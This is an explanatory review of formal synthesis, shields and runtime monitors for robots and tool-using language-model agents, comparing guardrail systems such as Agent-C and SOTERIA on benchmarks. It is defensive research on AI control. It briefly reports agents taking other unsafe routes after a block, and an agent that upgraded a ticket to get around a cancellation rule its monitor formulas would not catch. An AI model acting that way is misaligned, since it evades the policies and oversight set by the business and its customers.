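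In the paper's example, a robot has five rooms to visit. One path leads to Room 1. On the other, the environment sends the robot either towards Rooms 2 and 3 or towards Rooms 4 and 5. With max-guarantee synthesis, the robot takes the path to Room 1, because that is the only room it can be guaranteed to visit. With max-observation synthesis, it takes the other path and visits two rooms, but the environment determines which two.

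An incremental version of max-observation synthesis also raises its guarantee when the environment turns out to be favourable. Suppose the delivery robot with a battery of 5 has parcels for both B and C. At the start, it can guarantee only the delivery to B. If it arrives there and the door is open, it can then guarantee both, so an incremental strategy must continue to C. A basic max-observation strategy could go straight home from B, because that delivery was all it could guarantee at the start.

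The experiments used 1,145 unrealizable specifications from the synthesis competition, each with 2 to 50 formulas. The programs treated each formula as a separate objective and had 300 seconds per specification.

| Method | Solved, of 1,145 |
|---|---|
| Max-guarantee | 1,060 |
| Max-observation | 1,005 |
| Incremental, by extending the basic method | 1,006 |
| Incremental, by a new algorithm | 1,008 |

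The new algorithm examines the game once, instead of once for each possible total, but it was not consistently faster in practice. Max-observation was slower in many cases because its targets can be complicated. For example, there are 4,845 ways to achieve 16 objectives out of 20, and the program has to represent all of them.

Max-observation guaranteed a higher total than max-guarantee for only 16 specifications, so the choice between them mattered little on these benchmarks. However, the benchmarks were not written as lists of separate wishes, and tasks for a real robot might involve more choices like the one between the two paths.

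Every objective on the list is a reachability property, so the list can't include a lasting limit such as never letting the battery run flat. The designer would have to enforce that limit separately. Even if it could be listed, the program might trade it off against making a delivery.

### When part of the state is hidden

So far the robot has been able to see the door from every room. If it can see the door only from B and C, it can't tell from A whether the door is open. With a battery of 6 this makes no difference, since the strategy moves to B in either case. With a battery of 5 and a door that is closed at the start, the robot can still complete the delivery, but it can no longer know this in advance, because the door may be open, in which case 5 units are not enough.

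A program handles hidden facts with a belief state, the set of all situations that fit what the agent has observed. An action is good enough only if it works in every situation in that set. The agent must also know when it has finished, so it may stop only when the task is complete for every possible value of the hidden variables.

Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, show how a hidden signal can delay a controller. Their example controller sets one switch and sees only one of two signals. If the hidden signal is on at the end, the switch must at some point have matched the visible signal. If the hidden signal is off at the end, the switch or the visible signal must at some point have been on. A controller that saw both signals could always finish in one step, but one that can't see the hidden signal has to meet both conditions.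 If the visible signal is off at first, this takes two steps, with the controller leaving the switch off to match the signal and then turning the switch on.

Synthesis with hidden variables is 2EXPTIME-complete, like synthesis without them. Tracking belief states as sets of situations could add another exponential, because a set of N situations has 2ᴺ subsets, and an earlier implementation had a triply exponential worst case. Alon and colleagues avoid this by representing a belief state as one formula that uses "and" to join everything that might remain to be satisfied. That formula is still a combination of the original subformulas, so the bound of 2^(2ⁿ) still applies.

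Alon and colleagues added this method to ltlfsynt and compared it with the best earlier tools, allowing 90 seconds per problem. To measure how much it helped to solve the game while building the automaton, they also tested a version that built the whole automaton first. Three families of problems already had hidden variables. The other four came from the synthesis competition, and for these they hid a random half of the environment's variables.

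| Problem family | Hidden variables | Times faster than the best earlier tool | Times faster than building the automaton first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | Original | 126.6 | 16.5 |
| Moving target | Original | 27.7 | 1.2 |
| Private peek | Original | 126.0 | 1.2 |
| Chomp | Random | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Nim | Random | 32.1 | 4.6 |
| Single counter | Random | 7,893 | 4.5 |
| Double counter | Random | 916 | 5.1 |

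Most of the improvement came from the new way of building belief states. The exception was Chomp, where the gain was much smaller and came almost entirely from solving the game along the way. The new tool also solved many problems that the earlier tools could not finish within the time or memory limits.

The problems are small games and counters, and hiding variables at random only crudely imitates a sensor whose view is blocked by a corner. The results show that hidden information no longer makes synthesis impractical on problems of this kind, but not how the method would perform on a model of a whole building, where the robot may be unsure about dozens of doors, people and parcels at once.

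## Blocking unsafe actions while the system runs

A synthesized strategy comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Many systems instead choose their actions with a neural network or a language model, and nobody can prove in advance that every choice will be safe. A program can still check each action such a system proposes against a formal model and block the unsafe ones.

### Shields

A shield is a monitor that allows an action only if every possible result lies in the safe winning region, the set of states from which the system can still guarantee that it will stay within its limit. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), researchers first defined shields for games between a system and its environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied them to agents that learn by trial and error. A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses,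 or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterward.

A shield should also interfere as little as possible, so it follows what *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) calls the maximally permissive strategy, which allows every action that belongs to at least one winning strategy. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of states.

For the delivery robot, with a door that closes for at most one step in a row, the shield has these thresholds:

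| Room | Door | Action | Least charge at which the shield allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Either | Move to A | 1 |
| B | Either | Wait | 2 |
| B | Open | Move to C | 4 |
| C | Open | Move to B | 2 |
| C | Open | Wait | 4 |
| C | Closed | Wait | 3 |

In B with 3 units of charge, the shield forbids the move to C but lets the robot wait or go home. With 1 unit in B, the robot must go home. In C with the door open and 2 or 3 units, the shield forbids waiting, because the door might close and leave the robot with too little charge to get out and home. When the door is closed, the robot in C can only wait. The shield never has to forbid this, because a shielded robot always has at least 3 units there.

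*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) proves that every policy is safe under a shield, both during and after learning. Even a robot that picked its actions at random would never run flat outside A. However, it might not make any deliveries, because this shield enforces the limit but not the task.

A shield, like a synthesized strategy, guarantees nothing once the environment does something the model rules out. The 2017 method counts any situation after that point as a win for the system, because the system can't prepare for every possible error in the model.

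### Looking further than the next state

A simpler monitor would block an action only if the next state broke the limit. Suppose the robot is in B with 3 units and the door is open. This monitor lets it move to C, where it arrives with 2 units. If the door then closes, the robot is trapped, like the robot in the earlier example that waited too long in C. After one more wait, the monitor would have to block every action the robot has left.

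To catch the mistake in B, the monitor would have to look three actions ahead. If the door could stay closed for 10 steps in a row, the monitor might have to look 12 actions ahead. A shield avoids this search during the run. It also examines only the next state, but it checks whether that state is in the winning region, which was computed beforehand to account for all later steps.

### Restraining bolts and certified controllers

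In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed restraining bolts, which influence a learning agent through its rewards. A bolt has its own sensors and a list of temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward. It tracks the formulas with automata and adds their rewards to those the agent earns for its task. The agent learns from experience how to collect both kinds of reward, so nobody has to model the environment first.

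A bolt penalizes violations but doesn't rule them out. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point and running flat outside A loses 10. If a hurried trip has a 5% risk of stranding the robot, the expected penalty is 0.5 points, so the trip is still worth making. The robot may also have to run flat several times in training before it learns to avoid the penalty. A shield prevents both problems if its model is correct.

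*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh et al., 2019) keeps a certified controller in reserve. It extends the Simplex architecture, a design used in avionics. An untrusted, high-performance controller normally runs the robot. At fixed intervals, a decision module checks whether the robot could break its limit within the next interval. If so, the module hands control to the certified controller, which performs less well but provably keeps the robot safe. SOTER adds a safe way to switch back once the robot has regained enough margin.

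Desai and colleagues' main example is a drone that patrols a city. Its off-the-shelf flight controller is optimized for speed, and at high speed the drone can overshoot and hit obstacles. The SOTER framework protects the route planner, the flight controller and the battery with separate modules. When the charge is low, the drone abandons its mission and lands. In simulation and on real drones, SOTER kept the drone safe even when the researchers inserted bugs into the untrusted controller. However, the case study assumes fixed and known obstacles, no wind, and reliable estimates of the drone's position.

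For the delivery robot, the certified controller could wait while the doors are closed and otherwise drive home and charge. The decision module checks the robot's state rather than a proposed action, so it intervenes more often than a shield. If the robot is in B with 3 units and an open door, the module has to send it home because the untrusted controller might drive into C, whereas a shield would still let the robot wait.

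### Rules for single tool calls

Language-model agents act mainly through tool calls, which are structured requests to programs such as databases and email servers. A monitor can read each call before it runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the defences shipped with such agents are mostly rules that each apply to a single call or prompt.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check, and a response. For instance, before a bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and require the user's confirmation if not. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or make the language model reconsider its plan.

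Wang and colleagues wrote rules for three kinds of agent. For an agent that runs computer code, 25 rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. With the rules in place, a household robot carried out no dangerous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories. Without them, it had carried out 78.57% of the dangerous instructions that involved breaking or dropping things. Its success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. The third agent, a self-driving system, obeyed traffic laws in all eight test scenarios. Checking a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

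These results depend on how well the conditions are written. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquids only onto listed objects such as houseplants, prevented 96 dangerous tasks by itself. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, one of them banned pouring altogether. Its rules for code caught 87.26% of the risky programs but often missed equally sensitive files that were not in its examples.

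### A finite transition system as a guardrail

A rule for single payments cannot enforce a daily limit unless the monitor records what the agent has already spent. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, therefore give the monitor a finite transition system whose states contain only security-relevant facts. In their payment example, a state consists of the total paid out so far, the daily limit and the agent's privilege level. These start at 0, 500 and 1. Two rules must always hold:

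- The total never exceeds the limit.
- The limit can differ from 500 only if the privilege level is at least 10.

Suppose an agent tries to send 600 in three payments of 200. The first two go through, but the monitor blocks the third because it would bring the total to 600, more than the limit allows. The agent can't raise the limit first because its privilege level is too low. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once, does the checking in 0.44 milliseconds on average.

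In this example, the monitor made no errors with any of the five models that produced usable runs. A conventional access-control system, which judged each action in isolation, was right in 50% of cases with four of the five models. A language model acting as judge was right in 43.3% to 100% of cases. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, so the monitor's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on messier tasks.

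The safety proof is by induction on the actions in a run. The starting state obeys the rules, an allowed action leads to another state that obeys them, and a blocked action leaves the state unchanged. Checking only the next state is enough here because doing nothing is always safe. The delivery robot cannot safely do nothing in C, where standing still drains the battery.

The "provably" in the title holds only if every action passes through the monitor and the agent's structured request describes exactly what will happen. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can exploit any danger that no rule covers.

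### Constraints on the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about sequences of tool calls while the language model is still generating the next call. Agent-C records earlier calls with their inputs and outputs, and can look up facts in the tools' own data. Its rule language has operators such as "Before" and "After". One rule for an online shop requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer.

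When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to determine whether some continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C blocks the call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C rewinds the generated text to the name of the tool and has the model continue differently. Commercial providers don't give access to the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the model's context instead.

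Agent-C's test is weaker than a shield's because it requires only that a compliant continuation exists, whereas a shield requires that the system can ensure one whatever the environment does. Agent-C's test would let the delivery robot leave B for C with 3 units, because the robot gets home if the door stays open. The difference matters less for the rule about orders, since opening an order too early breaks the rule immediately and no later event can undo the violation.

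### Predicting violations from past behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a violation while it can still be prevented. In one example, a household agent must not leave a hot stove unattended for more than 10 minutes. A monitor that reacts only when the time is up is too late to send the agent back.

ProbGuard learns a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state from the current one. It records past runs, reduces each moment to yes-or-no facts such as "the stove is on", and counts how often one combination follows another. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the chain gives that transition a probability of about 17%. During a new run, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and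 intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

In household tasks, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In tests on a self-driving system, ProbGuard also gave warnings before every violation in seven scenarios. In some scenarios, the threshold greatly affected how early the warning came. Raising it from 30% to 70% moved the warning for one collision from 0.34 to 23.87 seconds ahead.

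They learned each driving model from only 30 runs, far fewer than their statistical guarantee requires. The chain also reflects the behavior of the agent that produced the recordings, so a new version of the agent may need new recordings.

For a system that runs for months, the monitor must also limit how far ahead it predicts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) notes that the probability of a violation over an unlimited run is often 1, in which case a fixed threshold would block every action. Its method compares the available actions and allows those that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

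### The verifier tax

When a monitor blocks an action, the agent still has to find a safe way to complete its task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (*The Verifier Tax*, 2026) measured how often agents succeed at this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests for a shop and an airline. They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with and without a verifier that could reject a proposed action and give a reason. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.

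The table compares agents that had no verifier with agents whose verifier also received the company's policy. A run counts as safe only if the agent never violated the policy.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
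| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Verification intercepted up to 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy. It reached that rate with GPT-OSS-20B in the retail domain, where the agent never safely completed more than 0.6% of tasks. Verification also multiplied the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 2.0 to 2.8, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

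A verifier can block an unsafe action without giving the agent a safe one. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. A single violation that the verifier misses also makes the whole run unsafe, no matter how many others it catches.

Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe completion to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. The table doesn't support blocking as the cause, because agents without a verifier completed no more tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding comes from a single study and rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

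Agent-C produced a clear improvement on the same benchmark. Kamath and colleagues report that the share of tasks GPT-5 completed in compliance with the policy rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Their results by domain are as follows:

| Model and domain | Completed in compliance, without Agent-C | Completed in compliance, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
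| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 12.0% | 39.3% |

The average of the two GPT-5 rows, weighted by number of tasks, rises from 61.0% to 64.3%. The overall figures are different but also rise. Agent-C also helped when simulated customers tried to make the agent break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of such retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

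Stronger models explain part of the difference between the two studies. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed most retail tasks without help, so they were probably better at finding another route after a rejection. But model size can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models Sah and colleagues used, and it gained far more from Agent-C than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Agent-C compares each call with exact rules and the shop's records, so it can confirm that an order belongs to somebody else. A language model that reads the conversation has to judge this from the text, and Sah and colleagues found that their verifier had trouble telling whether the agent had taken an identifier from the company's records or made it up. Agent-C also makes the model try again during generation. For Qwen3-8B in the retail domain, rewinding part of a call led to 42.1% compliant completion,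 compared with 36.5% when Agent-C discarded the whole call and prompted again.

Finally, the two studies scored safety differently. Agent-C's perfect score measures compliance with the rules its developers encoded, while Sah and colleagues used a separate audit that also counted invented identifiers as violations. Without a monitor, Qwen3-8B completed 11.3% of retail tasks in compliance with Agent-C's rules, whereas the larger GPT-OSS-20B completed none safely under the audit. Some of the gap between the studies may therefore come from the scoring rather than the monitors.

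## Verifying the plans of tool-using language-model agents

When a monitor blocks a tool call, the agent may have no permitted way left to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans, instead of single actions, among the most important open problems in the field. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for agents that call tools. A language model writes a plan, a program verifies it before the first call, and a monitor checks each call during execution.

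### Tool contracts and policy formulas

SOTERIA needs two kinds of specification. The first is a tool contract, which covers a single call and consists of a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its output. The contract for a payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number.

The second kind is a policy formula, which covers the whole sequence of calls with their inputs and results. One airline policy requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it:

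∀c: Cancel ∃c′: NoFlown (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true)

For every call c that cancels a reservation, an earlier call c′ to the flown-status tool (c′ ≺ c) must have returned "true" for the same reservation. Other formulas restrict where a value may come from. For instance, a refund amount must derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make one up.

A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the company's written policy and the descriptions of its tools. People then compare the draft with the policy clause by clause. This took He et al. a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas, which can be reused for every task in the same domain. The formulas cover only rules that can be checked from tool calls, so they don't cover rules about what the agent may promise a customer in conversation.

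### Plans as guarded transition systems

SOTERIA's plans are guarded transition systems. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far, determines whether the plan can take that transition. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and a simplified policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking. A language model might write this plan:

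| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Fetch the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Compute the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | None | DO_CANCEL if hours ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the reservation | DONE |

The plan ends either in DONE, an accepting state, or in NOT_PERMITTED, a halting state in which the reservation is unchanged. The plan omits the flown-status check.

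The agent doesn't control the results of tool calls, just as the robot in the example doesn't control the door. The postconditions specify which results the agent must be prepared for, so a plan is a strategy. A language model proposes this strategy, so the verifier only has to check it.

Plans for longer tasks combine sub-plans, each covering one standard procedure. For example, a plan to cancel a reservation and refund the customer calls a cancellation sub-plan and a refund sub-plan. The verifier checks each sub-plan separately, then treats it as a single tool call with its own contract.

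### The three checks before execution

For each state s, the verifier computes a formula Σ(s) describing all the data the plan could have when it reaches s. It starts with the plan's inputs and follows the transitions, adding each guard and each tool's postcondition. Where several paths meet, it joins their formulas with "or". Dafny, an automated verifier, then tries to prove three things.

First, every call must meet its tool's precondition. If the plan calls tool a from state s under guard g, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply the precondition of a.

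Second, the plan must be able to make progress. Σ(s) must be satisfiable for every state before the end, since otherwise no run could reach that state. The guards leaving a state must also cover every case, as "hours ≤ 24" and "hours > 24" do in CHECK_RULES. If the model had written "hours < 24" and "hours > 24", a reservation made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the plan stuck, so the verifier would reject the plan. SOTERIA also forbids loops, so a plan that never gets stuck must end.

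Third, every possible run must satisfy every policy formula. To check this, the verifier numbers the steps, logs the calls to each tool named in a formula, and records which tools' results contributed to each variable. These records exist only in the proof. The verifier then treats "earlier than" as a comparison of step numbers and tests each formula at every point where the plan can end.

The cancellation plan passes the first two checks and fails the third. On the path to DONE, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of flown-status checks is empty. The formula requires a flown-status check that matches the cancellation, so it is false on this path. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED it is true, because nothing was cancelled. SOTERIA rejects the plan and returns the failed formula to the language model.

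The model can repair the plan by adding a flown-status check after LOOKUP. The plan must then cancel only on a branch where the check has returned "true", because the formula requires that result as well as the tool call.

In the main experiments, the model had eight retries to produce a plan that passed every check. If none did, SOTERIA used the plan that passed the most checks and warned the agent about the unproved formulas.

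A language model would be a poor substitute for Dafny here. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that having language models verify actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly because the models confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors.

Like a shield, the three checks enforce limits but do not ensure that the plan completes the task, so a plan that looked up the reservation and then stopped would pass.

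### Following the plan and recovering from a block

A language model receives the plan as a flowchart and chooses the tool calls during execution. SOTERIA shortens the flowchart as results arrive. For example, if the customer booked 26 hours ago, SOTERIA removes the branch that leads to cancellation.

The agent may depart from the plan, so the monitor evaluates the formulas on the agent's actual calls. Suppose the agent looks up the reservation and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace, finds no earlier flown-status check for that reservation, blocks the call and returns the reason. The flowchart shows the flown-status check as the next step. The agent makes that call, gets the result "true" and tries the cancellation again, which the monitor now allows. If the plan contains no alternative after a block, the agent has to find one itself.

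Some rules require an agent to follow one action with another. In one benchmark, an agent that writes a file must later read it back. A monitor can't enforce this rule by blocking the write, because the write itself is allowed. Instead, the verifier can confirm in advance that the plan includes the later read, and the monitor checks for any missing reads at the end of the task.

SOTERIA also has a strict mode, in which the agent may make only the calls the plan lists for the current state. This suits high-stakes work but can be needlessly rigid. For example, if the customer asks about a second reservation just before the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup, which is harmless and allowed in the ordinary mode.

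### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and a command line. τ²-bench is a successor to the customer-service benchmark in the verifier-tax study. They compared SOTERIA with an unguarded agent and with three runtime guardrails: AgentSpec; NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call; and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks preconditions and invariants.

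SOTERIA had no violations with any of the four models on any benchmark, whereas every other method had some in every case. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, first for SOTERIA and then for the best of the other four methods.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 / 50.0 | 35.1 / 20.2 | 11.6 / 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 38.6 | 16.3 / 2.3 |
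| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 / 30.0 | 56.1 / 31.6 | 9.3 / 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 / 56.0 | 90.4 / 46.5 | 18.6 / 11.6 |

The largest gain, with Opus on retail tasks, came mostly from getting the agent to act rather than from preventing violations. Even ignoring violations, the unguarded agent completed only 53.5% of these tasks. It often gathered everything it needed and then failed to act. In one case, it made 11 calls to prepare an exchange and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, whereas with a plan it always did.

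Enforcement reduced the number of tasks completed on Toolathlon. The unguarded Opus agent completed 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2%), but only 5 without a violation. SOTERIA completed 8, all without a violation. Many of the unguarded agents' violations were writing a file without first looking at the folder or without reading the file back afterwards. Such a run breaks a sensible precaution but may still produce the right file, so completing five fewer tasks may be a large sacrifice for preventing these violations.

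The table reports one run of each task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, this time allowing SOTERIA only three planning retries. SOTERIA completed an average of 50.8% of tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, but the confidence intervals overlap, so its advantage in completed tasks is uncertain in this setting. SOTERIA again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

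Planning also costs money. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 on average with SOTERIA and $0.32 without a guardrail, because SOTERIA writes a new plan after each customer message. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and that plan prevented enough wasted steps to reduce the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What verification, sub-plans and the monitor contribute

He and colleagues added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks. "Success" again means completion without a violation.

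| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone removed only three violations with each model, because the agent could ignore the verified plan. The monitor removed the rest and also raised success considerably, since an agent that has to correct a forbidden call can still complete the task properly.

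The comparison doesn't include the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the verified plan adds. The AgentSpec results are only a rough guide, because AgentSpec uses a different rule language and still let some violations through.

Sub-plans mainly made verification easier. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed retries when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write a single plan. The median plan shrank from 11 states to 8, and the share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%. The model often kept violating policy formulas across retries without sub-plans, whereas most of the remaining failures with sub-plans were syntax errors, which are easier to fix.

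### What zero violations means

As with Agent-C, the perfect score measures compliance with the formulas the monitor enforces. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company applying the method to a new domain would start with draft formulas that had not been audited and corrected in this way.

An example from He and colleagues shows how a formula can fail to capture a rule's purpose. An unguarded agent had a reservation that didn't qualify for cancellation, so it upgraded the ticket to business class, which the policy allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit, but their cancellation formula checks only whether an earlier lookup showed a business-class ticket. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and confirmed that no flight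 had been flown would satisfy all 24 airline formulas as the paper lists them.

The formula for compensation is also looser than the rule. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount without checking which happened, so the monitor would let an agent pay $100 per passenger for a delay.

The proofs also assume that the contracts describe the tools correctly. SOTERIA tests part of this assumption by comparing each result with the postcondition, and it aborts the run if they don't match. This check catches a cancellation tool that returns an active reservation, but not one with an unlisted side effect, such as deleting the customer's seat preferences.

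### Verifying schedules, workflows and policy code

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) checks everyday plans, such as a week's schedule. A language model writes the plan and translates the user's rules into temporal logic, and the user confirms each rule in plain English. A model checker, a program that examines every state of the plan, then reports any rule the plan breaks. The language model gets up to three attempts at the plan. He and colleagues point out that these plans are lists of steps without branches and that nothing enforces the rules during execution.

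Users can also set how strict each rule is. The checker is less likely to test a plan against a lenient rule, so a "valid" verdict gives less assurance here than in SOTERIA.

Twelve participants in a study by Lee and colleagues rated the full system higher than a plain language model for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. The study did not measure how many plans were correct, but it does show why people should confirm the rules. Without that step, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules.

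One of VeriPlan's templates translates "after the children are picked up from school, there will be a designated playtime" into two separate formulas, one for the pickup and one for the playtime. Neither formula requires the pickup to happen before the playtime, which is the same mistake as using F C ∧ F A for the delivery robot.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) verifies the workflow that a developer writes for an agent before the agent is given a task. The tool extracts a graph of steps from programs written in four common agent frameworks, so nobody has to build a model by hand. It then looks for defects such as dead ends. In one email workflow, the developer forgot to connect the step that drafts a reply to the step that sends it, so ordinary emails would never get an answer. To check that a person must approve a sensitive action, the tool deletes all the human steps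 from the graph and tests whether the action is still reachable.

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows to test the tool, and it found all five that had structural defects. Because the workflows were written for the test, the result gives little evidence of how common such defects are in practice. The tool checked a graph of 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second. It is fast partly because it ignores the conditions on branches, so it may warn about a path that no run can take. SOTERIA's guards avoid many of these false alarms.

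Agentproof can also check rules about order, but its rule for approving software deployments, "deploy, then eventually approve", puts the approval after the deployment. Under the paper's definition, a workflow breaks this rule only if it deploys a second time before any approval, so a workflow that deploys once without approval passes.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the function that allows or denies an agent's actions, rather than the agent's plan. A language model writes this function in Python from a safety request, along with the conditions the function must satisfy. A program verifier proves that the code meets those conditions, and the function then checks each action during execution. A person still has to confirm that the conditions express the request. Another language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text, so a verified function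 can wrongly allow or deny an action if that model extracts an incorrect amount or name.

The most useful comparison in Miculicich and colleagues' work concerns what happens after the guard detects a violation. They tested five responses with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a benchmark of attacks that try to make an agent misuse its tools:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
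|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Giving the agent an explanation without blocking it let some attacks through, and blocking it without an explanation left many tasks unfinished. SOTERIA also gives a reason when it blocks the agent, and its flowchart adds a next step that the verifier has already checked.

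## When the model is wrong, and whether the open world can be modelled

SOTERIA's proofs depend on its tool contracts, just as the delivery robot's strategy depends on a rule about the door. If a tool doesn't behave as its contract specifies, or the door doesn't follow the rule, the outcome depends on how soon the system detects the problem and what it can still do.

### A door that stays closed for two steps

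The designer assumed that the door is never closed for more than one step in a row. The robot has a battery of 6 units and follows the strategy computed earlier. On this trip, the door closes behind it in C and stays closed for two steps.

| Room and charge | Door | What the rule allows next | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 6 | Open | Open or closed | Move to B |
| B, 5 | Closed | Open | Wait |
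| B, 4 | Open | Open or closed | Move to C |
| C, 3 | Closed | Open | Wait |
| C, 2 | Closed | The door has broken the rule | No safe action |

In the last row, the robot is trapped, as in the first section, because 2 units are too few to wait and then get home.

No observation contradicted the rule until the last row, when the robot became trapped. In B, the door closed for one step and opened again, as the model predicted. The shield would also have approved each action, since 4 units is enough to enter C if the rule holds.

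The robot was vulnerable because it entered C with the least charge the shield allows. At that charge, a single reaction that the model excludes can push it out of the winning region. If the door had instead stayed closed for two steps while the robot was in B, the robot would have detected the error with 4 units left and could have gone home.

### Checking the model during the run

A monitor can check the rule about the door by counting how many steps in a row the door has been closed. The robot can see the door from A, where waiting uses no charge, so it could watch from there before its first delivery. Seeing the door closed for two steps in a row would disprove the rule at no risk. However, a day without seeing this would not prove the rule, which may hold while the robot is in A but fail when people are using the corridor near C.

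The monitor can also compare each action's result with its predicted effect. With the worn battery from the first section, which loses 2 units per move, the robot would reach B with 4 units instead of the predicted 5. It could then turn back at once and reach A with 2 units.

An error that affects every move shows up on the first one, usually while the robot can still retreat, but a rare event may first occur when it no longer can. This kind of check can also find differences only in facts that the model contains, so it would miss the scraped doorframe.

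### Safety margins and layered models

A margin is a reserve for events the model excludes. The designer could require 5 units instead of 4 for the move from B to C. The robot would then enter C with at least 4 units and could survive a door that stays closed for two steps. In the run above, the robot would have gone home from B.

With a battery of 6 units, the robot is no longer guaranteed to deliver if it keeps this margin. If the door closes each time the robot arrives in B, the robot has only 4 units left when the door reopens, so it must go home, recharge and try again, perhaps forever.

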